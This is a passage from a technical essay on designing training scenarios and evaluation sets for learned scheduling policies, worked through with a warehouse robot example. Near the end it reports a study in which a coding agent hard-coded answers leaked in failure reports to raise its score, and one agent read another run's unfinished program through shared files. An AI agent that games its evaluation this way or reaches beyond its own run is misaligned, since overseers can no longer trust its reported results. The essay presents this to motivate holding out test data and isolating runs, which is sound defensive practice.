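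Zeng and colleagues expect such starts to force an agent to reason about the rules from its first decision, but none of their main experiments isolates the effect. The experiments compare stages of training, two training algorithms and two temperatures for the simulated customer. The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 40.7% to 62.7% after it imitated about 3,000 successful conversations, and to 79.5% after reinforcement learning, but both stages used tasks built from these start states. Measuring the effect of the start states would require training a second agent with the same rules and tools but ordinary start states, then testing both agents on both kinds of task.

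The test should include many routine requests, because an agent that has always started near a limit might refuse too readily. Jiang and colleagues' distinction suggests that this risk is smaller than with black ice, because the agent can detect the unusual start by looking up the number of bookings before it answers.

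## Designing the scenarios behind a training reward

Suppose a company wants to train a policy for a warehouse in which robots carry shelves to workstations, where people pick the items. *SOAR* (2026), which describes a scheduler for this kind of warehouse, divides the problem into two decisions: which workstation and shelves serve each order, and where each robot goes next. The policy will make both decisions, and its score is the number of orders that leave on time in a day. In this invented example, the warehouse's current hand-written rule scores about 2,000, and luck makes the daily score vary with a standard deviation of 100.

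### What varies, and what the generator leaves constant

The designer starts by listing everything that can differ between two real days, then notes how the generator treats each item.

| In the warehouse | In the generator |
|---|---|
| Number of orders in each hour | Varies from half to twice the normal volume |
| Products that customers order | Popularity varies between scenarios |
| Where stock sits in the morning | Varies between scenarios |
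| Robot breakdowns | Random, at the recorded rate |
| Staff picking speed | Varies between workstations |
| Floor plan | Constant |
| How robots accelerate, brake and turn | Constant speed, instant turns |
| Aisles blocked by dropped goods | Missing |

The last three rows need the most thought. A constant floor plan is harmless if the policy will only run in this building. Instant turns are a simulator quirk that the policy may exploit, and the scenarios don't cover blockages. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *It Takes Two to Tango* that existing warehouse simulators often leave out differences in how robots move and random failures during a run.

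Some items also vary together. December may bring high volume, unusual products and slow temporary staff. If the generator draws these three independently and each has a 10% chance, all three occur together in only about one scenario in 1,000. Drawing the season first and then the other items from that season's records avoids this.

The next step is to count distinct scenarios. Different seeds often produced the same Sokoban board, but exact duplicates are rare in a warehouse because arrival times can differ by fractions of a second. Checking only for exact duplicates can therefore make the scenarios look more varied than they are. If the generator picks one of 60 recorded days and shifts each arrival by a few seconds, a million seeds give a million different order lists but only about 60 different days. Comparing coarse features, such as hourly volumes, the most popular products and the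 robots out of service, gives a better count.

All variants of one recorded day should go into the same set, or the held-out scenarios will be near-copies of the training ones. Splitting the records by date is a simple way to do this. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* split a record of about 20,000 Alibaba jobs this way, training Decima on the first half and testing it on the rest.

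The length of a training run should also be random. Decima ended runs at random times drawn from an exponential distribution, so the expected time remaining was the same however long a run had lasted. The warehouse simulator can end its training runs the same way and use full days for testing.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

To compare policies A and B, the designer runs both on the same scenarios and averages the differences between their scores. If the scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference in one scenario is

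σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

With both standard deviations at 100 and a correlation of 0.9, this is 10,000 + 10,000 − 18,000 = 2,000. With separate scenarios for each policy, the last term disappears and the variance is 20,000. To estimate the average difference to within m points at 95% confidence, the designer needs

n = (1.96 / m)² × variance of the difference.

For m = 5, that is about 310 shared scenarios, or about 3,070 separate ones per policy. Common random numbers reduce the number of scenarios needed about tenfold here. The correlation is assumed, but the designer can instead run both policies on about 50 shared scenarios and measure the variance of the differences directly.

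Researchers often use far fewer scenarios. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026), which optimises warehouse floor plans, tests each method's best plan on 10 simulation seeds. With ten shared scenarios, this design would have a margin of about 30 orders, so it could detect only large differences.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy, comparing government policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the 95% interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairing in the same runs widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

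Sharing scenarios makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative, which could happen if one policy does well on busy days and the other on quiet ones. With a correlation of −0.5, the warehouse comparison would need about 4,610 shared scenarios.

A single extra random draw can make two runs with the same seed use different random numbers for the same events (see the PEGASUS section). In an example from *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026), a simulated placebo vaccine has no effect, but each vaccination uses one extra draw, so different people fall ill. Separate random-number streams limit the problem, but an extra draw still shifts every later draw in its own stream.

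Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

U = g(seed, event).

The number for "robot 12, breakdown check, minute 340" is then the same whatever happened earlier. The outcome can still depend on the policy. For example, the robot might break down if U is below a probability that rises with the distance it has travelled. The placebo is also a good test. If adding a draw that affects nothing changes any result, the random numbers are misaligned. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that aligning the draws greatly reduced the number of runs needed in some disease-modelling applications.

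### New scenarios for every update

A large network could memorise a fixed set like Ng and Jordan's, so the warehouse design shares scenarios within an update and draws new ones for the next. Mao and colleagues give an algorithm for this:

1. Draw a new sequence of arrivals.
2. Run the current policy on it several times.
3. Use half of the runs to estimate the score to expect on this sequence, and compare the other half with that estimate. Then swap the halves.
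4. Update the policy and return to step 1.

Swapping the halves means no run affects the estimate used to judge it. The researchers prove that such a comparison doesn't bias the updates if the policy's actions don't influence the arrivals. Breakdowns that depend on distance travelled would violate this condition, but the random numbers used to generate them would still meet it if each number depends only on the seed and the event.

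The warehouse policy could use 32 scenarios per update and run each one eight times. Over 10,000 updates it would train on 320,000 scenarios, each used in only one update. The experiments with dispatchers and Decima support sharing scenarios in this way, but the exact split between scenarios and repeats is a judgement.

GRPO and similar methods for language models already compare several attempts at one task. According to *ROSE* (2026), the simulated environments for these attempts start from the same state. Later random events can still differ, so one attempt may score badly only because a tool failed.

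*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested whether it helps for attempts at the same task to share the same random faults. A two-billion-parameter Qwen model handled customer requests in a simulated back office where 25% of tool calls failed. In one version, all eight attempts at a task faced the same schedule of faults, and each new group of eight got a new schedule. In the other, every attempt had its own schedule. At the start of training, the fault schedule explained about a third of the variance in rewards.

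After training, the models with shared faults completed 66.8% of test tasks under faults, compared with 61.8% for the others. They did better in all three training seeds, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. But the main criterion, which Sakib had set in advance, was success over the whole of training. One seed showed no improvement on that measure, so the experiment missed its criterion. A second experiment, in which the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct results, found no clear difference in learning. These results are encouraging but weak evidence for language models.

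It also shows two possible drawbacks of sharing faults. First, all eight attempts earned the same reward in more than half of the groups with shared faults, compared with about 13% otherwise, and GRPO gets no training signal from such groups. Some of the lost variation was only luck, but the counts don't show how much. Second, each update included 24 fault schedules instead of 192. This didn't visibly hurt performance on two kinds of fault absent from training, where the models trained with shared faults scored 2.3 points higher.

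Reducing noise in reward comparisons doesn't always reduce noise in the policy updates. In a small mathematical example, Sakib shows that sharing grading errors lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the update. A shared error removes the learning signal from the whole group, whereas separate errors partly cancel.

### Separate sets for training, selection and the final test

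Training saves many versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and the designer has to pick one. Scores from different updates aren't directly comparable because the training scenarios change with every update, so the design runs every checkpoint on a second set of 310 fixed scenarios. A third set is used once, at the end, to test the chosen policy. This set needs about 1,540 scenarios to estimate the policy's average to within 5 orders, because common random numbers make only comparisons between policies more precise.

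The second set becomes less reliable each time it is used to choose a checkpoint, because the choice favours checkpoints that happen to suit its scenarios. With a correlation of 0.9, a tenth of the variance is luck specific to one policy, which gives a standard deviation of 31.6 orders in one scenario and 1.8 in the average over 310. If 100 checkpoints were equally good and their specific luck was independent, the best would look 2.51 × 1.8 = 4.5 orders too good, nearly as much as the 5-order difference the set was meant to detect. This bias usually grows more slowly across successive checkpoints, because they share more of their luck, but it grows faster when a search builds on its earlier successes.

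A reasonable rule is to replace the set after 100 comparisons and rescore the current best policy on the new one. The number comes from this arithmetic and has not been tested in any experiment here. A generator can easily supply new scenarios, but recorded days are scarce. A day used for selection can move to the training set, but it should never move back.

The evidence for a separate final test is more direct. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, scored its winning programs again after selection. The new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks and higher on the other two. Averages over a few runs can also be unreliable. On one of the paper's tasks, each run either succeeds with a score of about −130 or fails with −200, so one program averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten.

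If an AI agent is writing the policy, the designer also has to limit what the agent can learn from the evaluation. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write programs that identify which verses of the Quran appear in a speech transcript. At first, the score came from the same recordings the agents worked on, and the failure reports included the correct answers. Codex's three final programs each contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

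The researchers then held out 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the answers from the reports, told the agents about the held-out set and isolated the runs from each other. They isolated the runs because one agent had read another run's unfinished program through shared version-control files. After these four changes, the hard-coding disappeared, but the researchers made them all at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. It also used fixed recordings instead of a simulator.

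For the warehouse, the hidden seeds should be stored on a machine that the agent can't read, as in *EdgeBench*. That benchmark also scores the agent's work at fixed intervals but doesn't show the agent the scores, so its designers can follow progress without giving the agent more feedback to fit.

The judge could report only whether a submission beats the current best by more than 5 orders. Twenty such answers can form about a million different sequences (2²⁰), so the hidden scenarios can steer the agent towards at most about a million different programs. Exact scores would allow far more. This is a reason both to keep the answers brief and to cap the number of submissions, but it doesn't determine where to set the cap.

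### Finding the cause of a gap

The designer can now change one thing at a time and see where the policy's advantage disappears. The following results are invented:

| Test | New policy | Present rule | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios | 2,150 | 2,000 | 150 |
| New seeds, same generator | 2,141 | 1,995 | 146 |
| Changed generator, same simulator | 1,840 | 1,800 | 40 |
| Original generator, second simulator | 1,910 | 1,890 | 20 |

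The new policy's lead over the present rule is more informative than its score, because some tests are harder for any policy. Under the changed generator, the new policy ships 310 fewer orders than in training, but the present rule also ships 200 fewer, so the lead shrinks by only 110 orders.

New seeds barely reduce the lead, so the policy hasn't memorised its training draws. The changed generator, with later demand peaks and a different mix of products, reduces the lead by more than 100 orders, which suggests that the training scenarios covered a narrow range. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) trained a policy on one floor plan and ran a similar test on four others, with shorter aisles, longer aisles or rearranged docks. The paper reports useful robustness to these changes, although every plan had the same overall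 size.

A smaller lead could also mean that the new days offer less room for improvement. To find out, the designer can train another policy on the changed generator. If that policy leads by 45 orders, the original policy's lead of 40 is good, but if it leads by 130, the original training was too narrow. The Decima paper includes a similar comparison, with a version trained on the test workload.

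The second simulator adds acceleration, braking and failures during a run. The lead nearly vanishes there, which suggests the policy has learned to rely on instant turns. Xu and colleagues built a simulator with such details and report that leading algorithms often do poorly in it. Their result alone doesn't show that those algorithms exploited quirks, because the added constraints also make the task harder. Retraining in the second simulator would help tell the two explanations apart.

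The two simulators may share an error, so the last test is a trial in the real warehouse. The two policies can't handle the same orders there. If they take turns for 30 days each, the margin of error is about 50 orders, and reducing it to 30 would take about 85 days each. A trial can therefore reveal only large failures.

When the policy performs badly one day, the designer can replay that day's recorded orders and breakdowns in the simulator. If the policy also performs badly in the replay, the generator probably lacked such days. If it performs well, the simulator is probably wrong. This suggestion is based on reasoning, and the replay will mislead if the records omit something important, such as a blocked aisle.

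### What the design costs

Evaluation adds little computation when the policy is a network. Training takes 10,000 × 256 = 2.56 million runs. A hundred selection checks add 31,000 runs, and a final test of both the new policy and the present rule adds about 3,100. Together, these increase the number of runs by a little over 1%.

A search over programs uses most of its simulation to score candidates. A first round of 30 shared scenarios gives a margin of about 16 orders, which is enough to discard the weakest candidates. Cheng and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI-written systems software, starting with a rough cost model, then moving to more detailed simulators and finally the real system. They base this advice on their experience with case studies and don't compare it with other arrangements.

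Changing the scenarios makes the training score noisy. An average over 32 scenarios has a standard deviation of roughly 18 orders, so a rise of 20 orders from one update to the next is weak evidence of improvement. The selection set gives a steadier curve, but every decision based on that curve, including when to stop, counts as a use of the set.

Scenarios that change can still be reproducible if the designer logs every seed along with the versions of the generator and the simulator. But *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) warns that the same seed can give different results, especially on graphics processors. *Habitats* (2026) lists its three seeds but also calls a language model without passing it a seed, so its runs may not be exactly repeatable. For the selection and final sets, storing the orders and random events themselves is safer.

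Hidden seeds must stay secret during training, but the designer can publish a *hash* of the seed list beforehand and reveal the seeds afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list, so outsiders can check that nobody swapped the scenarios after seeing the results, though it doesn't prevent overfitting. The seeds should be long random numbers, because anyone could find short ones by trying every possibility against the hash. Sakib had two independent services timestamp a hash of the experimental plan, and Askarbekuly and colleagues recorded hashes of their data and scoring program before any run.

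Training on varied scenarios still makes a policy more cautious. Decima completed jobs more slowly after training on mixed workloads than after training on the test workload alone, but giving it the time between job arrivals recovered part of the loss. The warehouse policy should therefore receive a forecast of the day's volume, if the real warehouse has one.

Stress scenarios, such as a day when a quarter of the robots fail, might make up a tenth of training. In the selection and final sets, they should appear only as often as they do in reality, with a separate score for stress days. If they also made up a tenth of the selection set, the designer would choose the checkpoint best suited to a warehouse where one day in ten is a stress day.
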